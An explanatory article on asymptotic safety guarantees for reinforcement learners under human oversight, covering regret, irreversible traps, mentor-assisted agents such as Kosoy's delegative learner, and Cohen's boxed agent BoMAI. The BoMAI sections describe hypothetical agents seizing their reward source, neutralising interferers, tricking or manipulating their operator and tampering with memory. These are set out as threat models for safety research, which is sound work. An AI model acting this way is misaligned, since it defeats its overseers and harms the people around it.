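# Asymptotic safety guarantees for reinforcement learners under human oversight

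## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. An asymptotic safety guarantee is a theorem about how such an agent behaves as some quantity, usually the length of time over which reward counts, grows without bound. It states that the agent comes to do about as well as some reference without ruining its prospects on the way. Many of these theorems include a human overseer, who can take over a decision or forbid an action. The overseer is needed because an agent ordinarily finds out what an action does by taking it, and after some actions it cannot try again.

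### States, rewards and regret

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent observes the current state of the world and chooses an action. It receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, a condition called the Markov property. A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

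*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per unit of time. The safe route takes 20 units. The direct route takes 10 but passes through a crowd, where someone has a 1% chance of destroying the robot on each trip. If a whole trip counts as one step, this is an MDP with two states, "working" and "wrecked", and two actions. The safe route gives a reward of 80 and leaves the robot working. The direct route gives a reward of 90 with probability 0.99; otherwise it gives no reward, and the robot is wrecked and earns nothing from then on.

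The value of a policy from a given state is the expected sum of future rewards. That sum can be infinite if the future is endless, so rewards are usually discounted by multiplying a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Rewards much more than 1/(1−γ) steps away hardly matter, so that number serves as the agent's horizon. Always taking the safe route has value 80/(1−γ). The value V of always taking the direct route satisfies V = 89.1 + 0.99γV, so V = 89.1/(1−0.99γ). With a horizon of 10 trips (γ = 0.9), the direct route is slightly better, at 817 against 800. With a horizon of 100 trips (γ = 0.99), it is far worse, at about 4,480 against 8,000. The two routes have equal value at a horizon of a little over 12 trips, and the safe route is better at longer horizons.

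Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy. At γ = 0.99, a robot that always goes through the crowd has a regret of about 3,520 against the optimal policy. The choice of reference matters, and it varies between papers. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) measures regret against the optimal policy, while *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) measures it against the policy of a human mentor, who may be worse than optimal. A learner's regret includes whatever it loses while finding out how the world works. If total regret grows more slowly than the horizon ("sublinear" regret), the average loss per step shrinks to zero, which is usually what it means formally to say that an agent learns. With linear regret, the agent keeps losing a fixed share of the available reward however long it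 runs.

A trap is a state from which the best achievable long-run value is permanently lower than before. Kosoy defines long-run value exactly by multiplying value by (1−γ), which turns the sum into an average reward per step, and letting γ approach 1. The working robot has a long-run value of 80 and the wrecked one 0, so "wrecked" is a trap. A flat battery that makes the robot miss three trips is not a trap, because the long-run value stays at 80. A catastrophe is an irreparable error, which in an MDP means entering a trap.

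Kosoy counts an action as safe only if it does not lower the expected long-run value at all. A single trip through the crowd lowers that value from 80 to 79.2, so the direct route is unsafe by this definition even though the robot survives 99 such trips in 100. A robot that took any fixed risk of ruin at every step would almost certainly be ruined over a long enough horizon.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

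So far, the dangers of the crowd were known in advance, but a learner starts without such knowledge. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a small example they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where every later step gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to Hell, where every later step gives a reward of 0. The agent can never leave either state. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which action leads to Heaven and which to Hell.

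Suppose the agent acts for T steps and the first step gives the same reward whatever it does. A wrong choice then loses T−1 in reward. The agent has seen nothing that differs between the two worlds before it chooses, so it must take action 1 with the same probability p in both. Its expected regret against the optimal policy is (1−p)(T−1) in the world where action 1 leads to Heaven and p(T−1) in the world where action 1 leads to Hell. These sum to T−1 for every p, so at least one is (T−1)/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected regret of exactly (T−1)/2 in each world, and no learner without prior knowledge can guarantee less in both. The lowest expected regret it can guarantee is 499.5 over 1,000 steps, and this grows linearly with T.

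Neither more computation nor more data helps. Before its first step the agent has no information about which world it is in, and after that step it knows, but too late for the knowledge to be useful. Kosoy gives a variant in which the good action keeps the agent where it is, with reward 1 per step, and the bad action sends it permanently to a state with reward 0. Again, every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two worlds.

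Marcus Hutter used this argument in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, against the idea that one universal agent could come close to the best possible reward in every computable environment. In his example, the agent's first output leads to either heaven or hell, and two environments differ in which output leads where, so no single agent does well in both.

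### What the usual ways round it give up

Most regret bounds rely on an assumption that excludes Hell. An MDP is communicating, or strongly connected, if for any two states some policy has a positive chance of getting from one to the other. The textbook definition of "ergodic", which Baumann and colleagues quote, is stricter. It requires that under every fixed deterministic policy, the states form a single class that the process keeps revisiting. Writers on safe exploration often use the word for the weaker condition. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, for instance, call an MDP ergodic if a suitable policy can reach any state from any other. Under either condition there are no traps, so an agent can explore by favouring whatever it has tried least.

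Regret bounds for communicating MDPs, in which every state can be reached from every other, show how much learning guarantees depend on the assumption that mistakes can be undone. The diameter D of such an MDP is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. With S states and A actions, a standard algorithm has regret of order D·S·√(AT) after T steps, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better than order √(DSAT) across all such MDPs. Both bounds grow with D, so worst-case regret rises as mistakes take longer to undo. If some mistakes cannot be undone, D is infinite and the upper bound guarantees nothing.

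Few physical systems are ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own from a crash, and criticize researchers for presenting ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting problems. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare it with the convenient but unrealistic assumption that noise is Gaussian. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in the real one because it disregards the possibility of catastrophic failure.

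Episodic learning is an easier setting, in which the agent acts for H steps, then somebody returns it to the start and it tries again. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar et al., 2017) uses this setting and adds up the regret over episodes. Heaven or Hell is then trivial, because the agent loses at most H−1 in the first episode and chooses correctly in all the others.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) aims to reduce the human labour of resetting the environment, as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table and a person must put it back. The agent learns to predict which states are irreversible, avoids them and calls for a human when it judges itself stuck. On simulated manipulation tasks it needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps of training, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. But it still enters irreversible states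 while it learns to detect them, and help arrives only after the mistake. This is acceptable for a dropped object, but not for Kosoy's examples of a spacecraft and a surgical patient, where no one can restore the starting state and a simulation may not be faithful enough to train in.

Another approach leaves the traps in place but scores the agent only on what it does from its current position. Ortner's *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* takes this approach. A learner that tries every action will end up in some strongly connected part of the environment that it cannot leave, so the analysis treats that part as the whole environment and compares the learner with the best policy there. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent in Hell succeeds by this standard, because all its actions are now equally bad and none of them adds to its loss.

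Asymptotic optimality, a common goal for agents in very general environments, is lenient in the same way. Its strong form requires the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value to vanish over time, with both values measured from the history the agent has actually produced. Cohen and colleagues prove that this requirement is also dangerous. They assume that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. This is because the agent can never rule out that some neglected course of action would bring more reward, so it has to keep trying everything. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for no longer having any recognisable opportunity to destroy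 itself.

Without a human in the loop, the remaining assumption is that the agent starts with some knowledge of what is safe. In some of the work that Plaut and colleagues survey, the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic. In other work, it has a fully safe policy to fall back on and is periodically reset. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes less. Its algorithm visits only state-action pairs already known to satisfy a safety constraint, and expands that set as it learns. The paper tests the algorithm on a rover exploring an unfamiliar map.

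Moldovan and Abbeel start from a probabilistic belief about how the world works. They call a policy δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random time, a single return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ. Requiring a single policy matters when, for example, the way back from some place runs through the upper passage in one plausible world and through the lower passage in another. A way home exists in both worlds, but going to that place is unsafe because the agent would not know which passage to take. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means no known efficient method always works, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check and gives up some exploration.

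The test still depends on the belief that somebody supplied. It also penalises good irreversible actions along with bad ones. In the Heaven or Hell example, it would reject both actions at any demanding safety level, because the agent cannot leave Heaven either. Kosoy objects to supplying the knowledge as a specification for a more practical reason, which is that what people know about avoiding disaster is complex, partly intuitive and hard to write down.

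### Asking someone who knows

Without these assumptions, the agent faces what Plaut and colleagues call a multichain MDP, in which some states may be unreachable from others and nobody resets the world, so some moves cannot be undone. The delivery robot's world and Heaven or Hell are both multichain MDPs. Regret here is the difference between the rewards the reference policy would have collected and those the agent collects, with both starting from the same point and following their own paths. An agent in Hell therefore has regret T−1 if the reference policy went to Heaven.

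A human supervisor, called the overseer, can make this problem solvable. A mentor is an overseer who chooses the action when the agent asks, and each such request is called a query. A blocking overseer watches every proposed action and stops the catastrophic ones.

In Heaven or Hell, one query is enough for zero regret. The agent asks on the first step, and a mentor who knows which world they are in picks the right action. The impossibility argument no longer applies, because it required the agent to have the same information in both worlds before its first move, and the mentor's answer differs between them. But the mentor must be very reliable. If the mentor chooses correctly with probability q, expected regret against the optimal policy is (1−q)(T−1), which is linear in T for any fixed q below 1. Regret against the mentor's own policy is zero even when the mentor chooses Hell.

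A person cannot make every decision in a real problem, so the theorems must also limit the number of queries to the overseer. Kosoy proves such a result for a finite world and a mentor who avoids traps, and Plaut and colleagues prove one for worlds where the agent keeps encountering new states. Such results rest on an assumption about the world, often that it is an MDP, and an assumption that the overseer can recognise catastrophic actions, or at least avoid taking them.

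## What "asymptotically safe" promises and what it leaves open

In 2019 Michael Cohen, who had written several papers with Hutter about idealised learning agents, asked whether designers could aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit. He had recently proved a limit result himself, but he wanted an agent that is safe for its entire lifetime. His blog post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that a lifetime guarantee with no exceptions is impossible even for an ideal agent.

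### The cosmic-ray argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose somebody has built an agent that learns human values properly, in the sense that it knows which observations are evidence of what people would want on reflection.
2. Such an agent can arrive at almost any set of values, depending on what it observes. Some finite sequence of observations would therefore convince it that every human was better off dead.
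3. The agent's computer stores observations as bits, and cosmic rays occasionally flip bits. With a tiny but positive probability, they flip exactly the bits that write this sequence into memory.
4. So the agent has a positive probability of concluding that everyone is better off dead, and nobody can truthfully call it safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

Cohen adds that he is willing to take this particular risk, and his point is about what a theorem can aim for. He thinks the agent is presumably still asymptotically safe, because the fraction of flipped bits settles at a small constant over time and a competent learner should cope with that much noise. He concedes that this is hard to justify without a concrete design. The argument also has a gap, because it averages over the whole record of observations, and a single bad day within that record could be enough to kill people.

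One commenter doubted that the danger stays constant, since it would plausibly take more false data to mislead an agent that has already seen more data. Suppose, as a toy example, that misleading the agent in year n takes n independent bit flips, each with probability 0.001. The risk in year n is then 0.001ⁿ, and the total over unlimited years is about 0.001, nearly all of it in the first year. If one flip were always enough, the risk would be 0.001 every year, and the agent would be certain to go wrong eventually. Step 4 holds in both cases, so "not safe with probability 1" can describe an agent that will probably never go wrong as well as one that certainly will.

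Another commenter objected to the post's title because, in their view, the post shows only that nobody yet has concrete results for value learning beyond asymptotic ones. They suggested looking for a PAC-type ("probably approximately correct") bound, under which the agent is within ε of optimal by time T with probability at least 1−δ, where δ falls as T grows. A designer could use it to judge how long to wait and how confident to be. The commenter thought such bounds were probably available for MDPs but not for general environments. Even where one is available, a bound on how well the agent does by time T doesn't settle what the agent does before then.

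A third request was for the key assumptions behind the claim of asymptotic safety. The commenter had gathered from skimming that these were an MDP world and a human who can recognise which actions lead to catastrophes. Neither of the results discussed in the thread makes exactly those two assumptions. Cohen's theorem covers any world that a computer program with access to random numbers could simulate, and it doesn't require a human to recognise catastrophes. Kosoy's theorem assumes a finite MDP, but its mentor only has to avoid traps and sometimes act optimally.

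Kosoy replied to the post that delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent hands uncertain decisions to a mentor, is "safe not just asymptotically". Her theorem bounds regret against the optimal policy, so an agent cannot ruin its prospects early and still satisfy the bound. But her result is also a limit theorem, since the loss becomes negligible only as the horizon grows. "Asymptotic" therefore has two meanings in this literature. In Cohen's result, one agent runs for an unlimited time, whereas in Kosoy's, the designer builds a more cautious agent for each longer horizon.

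Participants in the thread also discussed worlds that are not finite MDPs. One proposed assuming that the mentor's path never strays too far from the optimal path, measured by the time needed to get back to it. The proposer answered the objection that getting back is usually impossible in the real world by arguing that most superficially reasonable actions have no very important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately. The exchange ended without producing a theorem.

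### Five kinds of guarantee

Much of the disagreement in the thread comes from using one word for several guarantees. At least five are worth keeping apart:

- *Vanishing risk per step*: the probability of a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, tends to zero as t grows.
- *Vanishing average regret*: total regret divided by the horizon tends to zero as the horizon grows.
- *Vanishing total risk*: the probability of any catastrophe within horizon T tends to zero as T grows.
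- *Lifetime safety with probability 1−δ*: the probability that a catastrophe ever happens is at most δ, a number fixed in advance.
- *Lifetime safety with probability 1*: the probability that a catastrophe ever happens is zero.

Vanishing risk per step is a very weak guarantee, because the total risk can still be large. Suppose the risk at step t is 1/(t+1)². The probability of surviving step t is then t(t+2)/(t+1)². When we multiply these probabilities over the first T steps, most factors cancel, and the probability of surviving all T steps is (T+2)/(2(T+1)). This is 75% after one step, 55% after nine, and 50% in the limit. The agent therefore has an even chance of eventual catastrophe, although its risk at step 1,000 is only about one in a million.

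If the risk is 1/(t+1) instead, the probability of surviving T steps is 1/(T+1), which is one in a thousand after 999 steps and tends to zero, so catastrophe is eventually certain. In general, an agent whose risk at each step is below 1 has some chance of surviving forever exactly when its risks add up to a finite number. For example, if the risk at step t is at most 0.01/(t(t+1)), the agent has at least a 99% chance of surviving forever, because its risks add up to at most 0.01.

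Vanishing total risk is a property of a family of agents, in which those built for longer horizons are more careful. For any single agent, the probability of a catastrophe within T steps cannot fall as T grows, so it cannot tend to zero unless it is always zero. Suppose an agent built for horizon T runs a risk of 1/T² at each step. Its total risk over T steps is then at most 1/T, which is 1% for T = 100 and 0.01% for T = 10,000. But if the agent built for 100 steps runs for 10,000, its total risk is about 63%. Plaut and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind, so anyone relying on it has to choose the horizon before switching the agent on.

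An agent can also have low average regret and still be certain to cause a catastrophe. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of 10,000 steps, an agent that acts optimally until the last 100 steps and then destroys everything loses at most 100 in reward, so its average regret is at most 0.01. If the agent always destroys everything in the last √T steps of a horizon of T steps, its average regret approaches zero as T grows, but the total risk is 100% at every horizon. Conversely, an agent that stays in a safe corner forever may run no risk and have linear regret. For this reason, *Learning with Catastrophes* describes a learning algorithm by two numbers: the probability of catastrophic failure, and the total reward assuming no catastrophe.

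### An agent with no use for the outside world

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) present the limit result behind Cohen's post in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They worry that a capable enough reward maximiser would do best by taking control of the source of its reward and neutralising anyone who might interfere. They design an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that in the limit gains nothing by doing so.

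BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI plans only for the rewards of the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens and all its remaining rewards are 0. BoMAI can influence the outside world only once the door is open, and by then the rewards it was planning for are fixed, so gaining power outside the room cannot increase them.

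A second person, the mentor, sometimes chooses all the actions for a whole episode. The probability of this is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn, from which Cohen and colleagues deduce that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum. The mentor therefore takes over less and less often but may never stop entirely, since probabilities of 1/i in episode i would satisfy the theorem and still add up to infinitely many takeovers. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn from the same position. Both results assume realizability, meaning that BoMAI gives some prior probability to the true world and to the mentor's true policy. That requires so many hypotheses that no real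 computer could run the algorithm.

The sealed room is not enough, because BoMAI acts on a model of the world that might be wrong. The most troublesome case involves the computer's own memory. In one model, the reward is whatever the operator types. In another, it is whatever number the memory holds, so BoMAI might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting something outside the room that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models make identical predictions about everything BoMAI has seen, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish them.

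Cohen and colleagues therefore favour the harmless model from the start. Each model is a program, and its prior probability shrinks by a factor β for every cell of memory it uses during an episode. A model in which the outside world stays frozen until the episode ends needs only enough memory to represent the room. A model in which the reward depends on outside events must also track those events, which should take more memory. They call a model "benign" if what it treats as reward does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode, and they call an agent "unambitious" if it plans with a benign model.

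The theorem's second assumption, on space requirements, is that any model that predicts the results of BoMAI's actual behaviour almost perfectly but is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. The evidence for this is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and found that among agents scoring above the median, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This supports the general idea that bigger systems take more memory to model, but it does not test whether dangerous models are bigger than harmless ones. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) later extended the penalty to cover a program's number of internal states, since doubling that number is worth one extra cell of memory.

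Under both assumptions, for any δ, a severe enough penalty ensures with probability at least 1−δ that BoMAI's preferred model is benign in every episode after some episode i₀. The proof shows roughly what "severe enough" means. If the true model starts with over 100 times the combined prior weight of all models that use more memory, the probability that those models keep returning as the preferred model is below 1%. A designer cannot check this ratio without knowing the true model. The theorem also doesn't limit i₀ or what BoMAI does before then, so it gives no bound on lifetime risk. It also assumes that nobody and nothing has tampered with the computer, an assumption the cosmic-ray argument drops.

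Cohen and colleagues admit that they have only informal arguments about the period before i₀. They mainly argue that BoMAI should learn very early, mostly while the mentor is in charge, that opening the door ends the rewards, and that it should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans. This is plausible but not part of the proof, though Cohen has said he suspects the agent is unambitious for its entire lifetime.

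The discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the post in which Cohen announced the result and offered prizes for criticism, shows how long that early period can last. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined an earlier version, which penalised models for computing time instead of memory. He supposed that simulating one episode honestly takes at least 10¹⁵ steps. A rival model could avoid nearly all of the penalty by storing precomputed answers for the first N episodes in a table, which would require only the few extra bits needed to specify N. The penalty would start to matter only once specifying N took more than about a trillion bits, and such numbers exceed anything physically meaningful. The limit theorem was correct, but its safety mechanism would have done nothing in any period of practical concern. Cohen accepted the point and eventually replaced the prior.

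Christiano objected more generally that asymptotic safety is easier to prove than it looks if one assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time. As long as the computer's memory stays intact, an agent that tampers because it expects more reward will see that prediction fail, and it can do this only finitely many times before it rejects the idea, so it becomes safe by trying unsafe things. Cohen answered that he had deliberately looked for a proof in which dangerous models are rejected without such trials. He had also considered leaving the mentor in charge for the first episodes to cover the risky period, but this did not fully work. The agent must also predict the results of its own behaviour accurately, and it learns to do so later the longer the mentor stays in charge.

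Cohen first called the agent "benign" but changed the term to "unambitious" after Wei Dai objected that it would still manipulate the operator into giving maximum reward if it could. The operator might then carry a persuasive and harmful idea out of the room, even though BoMAI had no interest in spreading it. The theorem rules out a motive for causing harm outside the room, but it doesn't guarantee that no catastrophe will occur.

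### Why a guarantee of optimality means trying everything

BoMAI only has to match its mentor. By contrast, an agent that must become optimal in every computable world has to keep trying everything until it is destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues prove this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* by constructing an alternative world.

Suppose a recognisable situation keeps recurring, and in it the agent has pressed a red button exactly five times and will never press it again. Now imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the sixth press, after which every reward is the maximum forever. Because the agent never presses the button a sixth time, it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the second world, however, the best policy at each recurrence is to press. The gap between the agent's value and the optimal value there never closes, provided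 that its actual rewards stay clear of the maximum in the long run. This contradicts the guarantee that the agent is asymptotically optimal in the second world. The same reasoning applies to any number of presses and to any computable course of action of finite length, so an agent with the guarantee must carry out every such course of action infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

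If a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the probability of surviving 100 attempts is at most about 37%, and of surviving 500 at most about 0.7%. With infinitely many attempts, the probability of survival is zero. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it is incapacitated and stops getting opportunities to try.

The agent may space these attempts further and further apart. Inq, an agent with the strong guarantee, explores with a probability that tends to zero. Its risk from exploration at each step can therefore vanish as in the 1/(t+1) example, with the same outcome. A weaker guarantee, in which the gap closes only on average over time, helps little, because Cohen and colleagues prove that under it any event that remains accessible in a fixed share of time steps eventually happens.

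Asymptotic optimality is fatal because it must hold in "every computable world", so the agent has to take seriously a world where the sixth press leads to paradise. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and so accepted that he might be missing something wonderful.

A Bayesian agent can make the same choice. In an example from the paper, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but with prior probability 1/2 the date never comes. Suppose the agent tries action 1 once at the start, keeps taking it if it gives 1, and otherwise returns to action 0 for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, this plan has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying action 1. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the date will never come is 102/103,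 and another attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so a sensible agent stops trying. If the date is step 200, the agent will never find out and is not asymptotically optimal. Whether it stops soon enough to avoid a real danger depends entirely on its prior.

In the post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen concludes that exploration is unsafe and that an agent should have a person or some other trusted entity explore for it. The paper describes an agent, Mentee, that works this way. Like BoMAI, Mentee is more likely to defer to a mentor when it expects to learn more by deferring, but it has no episodes and optimizes over its whole future. The probability that it defers tends to zero, and in the limit its value is at least the mentor's.

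Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid, where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that subtracted 30 points at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more points than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Because the mentor never made a fatal mistake, the test shows the benefit of good advice but provides little evidence about the effects of flawed advice.

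Mentee's guarantee has the same loophole as asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues point out that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and poor generalisation could still lead to its destruction when it acts on its own judgement. The theorem would still hold, because it compares Mentee with the mentor starting from whatever situation Mentee has reached. Closing the loophole requires a comparison that starts at the first step, which Kosoy's regret bound provides for a finite world.

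## A guarantee from a finite world and a sane mentor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) proves that an agent can learn in a world with traps, with every mistake counted from the first step, if it can ask a mentor who is safe but otherwise mediocre. In Kosoy's earlier work on delegation, only the mentor could see the reward and had to choose the optimal action more often than any other. In the 2017 post, the agent can see the reward, and Kosoy could require much less of the mentor. Her 2019 paper writes out the algorithm and gives a bound that is explicit except for one constant.

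### What makes a mentor sane

The proof classifies actions by their effect on long-run value. Let V⁰(s) be the long-run value of state s, and let Q⁰(s, a) be the long-run value an agent can still expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Kosoy writes A⁰(s) for the set of actions with the highest Q⁰(s, a). These actions count as safe because Q⁰(s, a) equals V⁰(s), so taking them loses no long-run value. For the working delivery robot, A⁰ includes the safe route but not the trip through the crowd. It also includes a day of standing idle, because a finite delay loses no value in the limit.

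The definition is weaker than it sounds because it is about expected value. Suppose the working robot could enter a race that wrecks it half the time and otherwise earns it an upgrade worth 160 per trip forever. Racing has an expected long-run value of 80, the same as staying out, so racing is "safe" and a sane mentor may do it. In *dimensional regret without resets*, a later post on worlds without traps, Kosoy distinguishes worlds where no action loses long-run value in expectation from worlds where long-run value cannot fall at all. The claim that a sane mentor never enters a trap is exactly true only in worlds without such even gambles.

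Safe actions can still waste any finite amount of time, so the theorem also uses Blackwell optimality to define a good action. An action is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. For the delivery robot, this means every discount factor above about 0.919, where the two routes have equal value. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same kind of threshold. When γ is close enough to 1, discounting only breaks ties between equally successful policies in favour of the quicker one, but a lower γ can favour a quick policy that succeeds less often.

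Every finite MDP has such a threshold. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) outlines the classical argument. At each γ, some policy from a fixed finite list is optimal, and the value of each policy on the list is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two different curves of this kind cross only finitely often, so the ranking of the policies stops changing after the last crossing. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell* (2023) proves that there is a single threshold below 1 above which any policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell optimal.

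With infinitely many states there may be no last crossing. For example, suppose an agent can choose any n, wait n steps, and then collect a reward of 1−1/n at every step forever. With a horizon of 100 steps it should wait about 10 steps, and with a horizon of 10,000 about 100. The best wait grows with the horizon, so no n is optimal for all γ near 1. This is one of several places where the proof needs a finite world.

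A mentor is ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- *Safety*: the mentor takes only actions in A⁰.
- *Competence*: the mentor takes some Blackwell-optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The 2017 post has a slightly weaker competence condition, accepting an action whose total loss of reward vanishes as the horizon grows. In the discussion under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy suggests that the mentor could instead need only a small chance of taking a "good enough" action, if the guarantee then compares the agent with the best policy made up of such actions.

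The mentor needs very little competence. Take a problem with one state and five actions, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. All five are safe, since the agent can always choose again, and a mentor who picks at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/5. An agent that asked this mentor at every step would lose 0.8 per step on average, forever. By the theorem, the agent's average loss shrinks towards zero, so the agent must become much better than its mentor.

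The safety condition requires the mentor's probability of taking an unsafe action to be exactly zero, because the algorithm allows the agent to take any action that the mentor takes with positive probability. If the mentor takes some fatal action once in a billion times, nothing in the algorithm prevents the agent from taking it at the first opportunity. The condition must also hold in every state that can occur, including states the mentor would never have reached alone. Kosoy called a related version of these requirements unrealistic for humans in the real world, and in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* she relaxes them for a mentor who cannot avert a catastrophe alone.

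### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each with probability 1/N. Each hypothesis pairs a transition rule with a mentor policy. The transition rule gives the probability of every next state for each state and action, and the mentor policy gives the probability of every action the mentor might take in each state. All the hypotheses share the same states, actions, starting state and reward function, so the agent knows which states are worth reaching but not how to reach them. The theorem assumes that one of the hypotheses is true and that each hypothetical mentor is ε-sane in the world it is paired with.

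Each hypothesis describes both the world and the mentor, so the agent can learn about a danger without experiencing it. In Heaven or Hell, a sane mentor never takes the action that leads to Hell. The two hypotheses are therefore that action 1 leads to Heaven and the mentor takes it, and that action 2 leads to Heaven and the mentor takes it. One query is enough to show the agent which is true.

The algorithm works as follows:

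1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, using its current beliefs as the probabilities. It adopts a policy that is Blackwell optimal under that hypothesis, made up of actions that the hypothetical mentor takes with probability above ε.
2. At each step, it checks the action this policy recommends. If the mentor has a positive probability of taking that action under every surviving hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise it queries the real mentor, who acts instead.
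3. It observes the new state, and the mentor's action if it asked, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
5. If it has discarded the hypothesis it drew, it spends the rest of the interval on any action that passes the test in step 2, and queries the mentor when no action passes.

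Drawing a hypothesis and acting on it for a while is an established method called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling. The agent tries likely hypotheses often and unlikely ones rarely. Kosoy adds the test in step 2, which the agent runs on its own hypotheses without consulting anyone.

To illustrate the test, suppose the delivery robot can also take a canal path. Under the hypothesis "deep", the path destroys the robot and the mentor always takes the road. Under "shallow", the path is the best route, but out of habit the mentor takes it on only one trip in ten. The road is safe under both hypotheses. Let η be 0.01.

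When the robot draws "deep", it takes the road without asking. When it draws "shallow", it would use the canal, but the mentor would never do so under "deep", so the robot asks. If the mentor takes the canal, "deep" is ruled out and the robot uses the canal without asking from then on. If the mentor takes the road, the odds of "shallow" are multiplied by 0.9. After 44 such answers, the probability of "shallow" is below 1%, and the robot discards it and stops asking. Without the 1% threshold, the probability would never reach zero, and the robot would keep asking forever, at longer and longer intervals.

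The agent can take an action it has never seen the mentor take, in a state it has never visited, if its remaining hypotheses agree that the mentor might take it. Kosoy explained this in the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, after a participant suspected that the agent is safe only because it repeats what it has seen the human do in each state. If it needed to see each state again, she added, regret would grow with the number of states, whereas her bound grows with the number of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues describe her bound as linear in the number of states, but that number does not appear in it. However, the agent generalises only as well as its hypotheses allow, and if all of them wrongly agree that an action is safe, it takes the action without asking.

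### The theorem

Kosoy multiplies regret against the optimal policy by (1−γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, this normalised regret also lies between 0 and 1, and 0.01 means that the agent loses one hundredth of the largest possible reward per step. A is the number of actions, and t̄ is the total reward lost to a recoverable mistake, averaged over the hypotheses. For example, if the agent loses three steps of full reward to a flat battery, the value is about 3. Formally, t̄ comes from how fast the normalised value of a state changes as γ approaches 1.

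If γ is above the Blackwell threshold of every hypothesis, then the normalised regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

C · [ ηN + t̄/T + √((1−γ)·T·ln N / η) + ((1−γ)·T·ln N / η²)·(1/ε + A) ]

where C is a constant that Kosoy does not calculate. The designer is free to choose η and T. A lower threshold reduces the ηN term and raises the two terms that have η in the denominator, and a longer interval reduces t̄/T and raises the same two. The best balance has η shrinking like (1−γ)^(1/4) and T growing like (1−γ)^(−1/4). This gives the corollary that, whichever hypothesis is true, normalised regret is below

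C · Ξ · (1−γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4).

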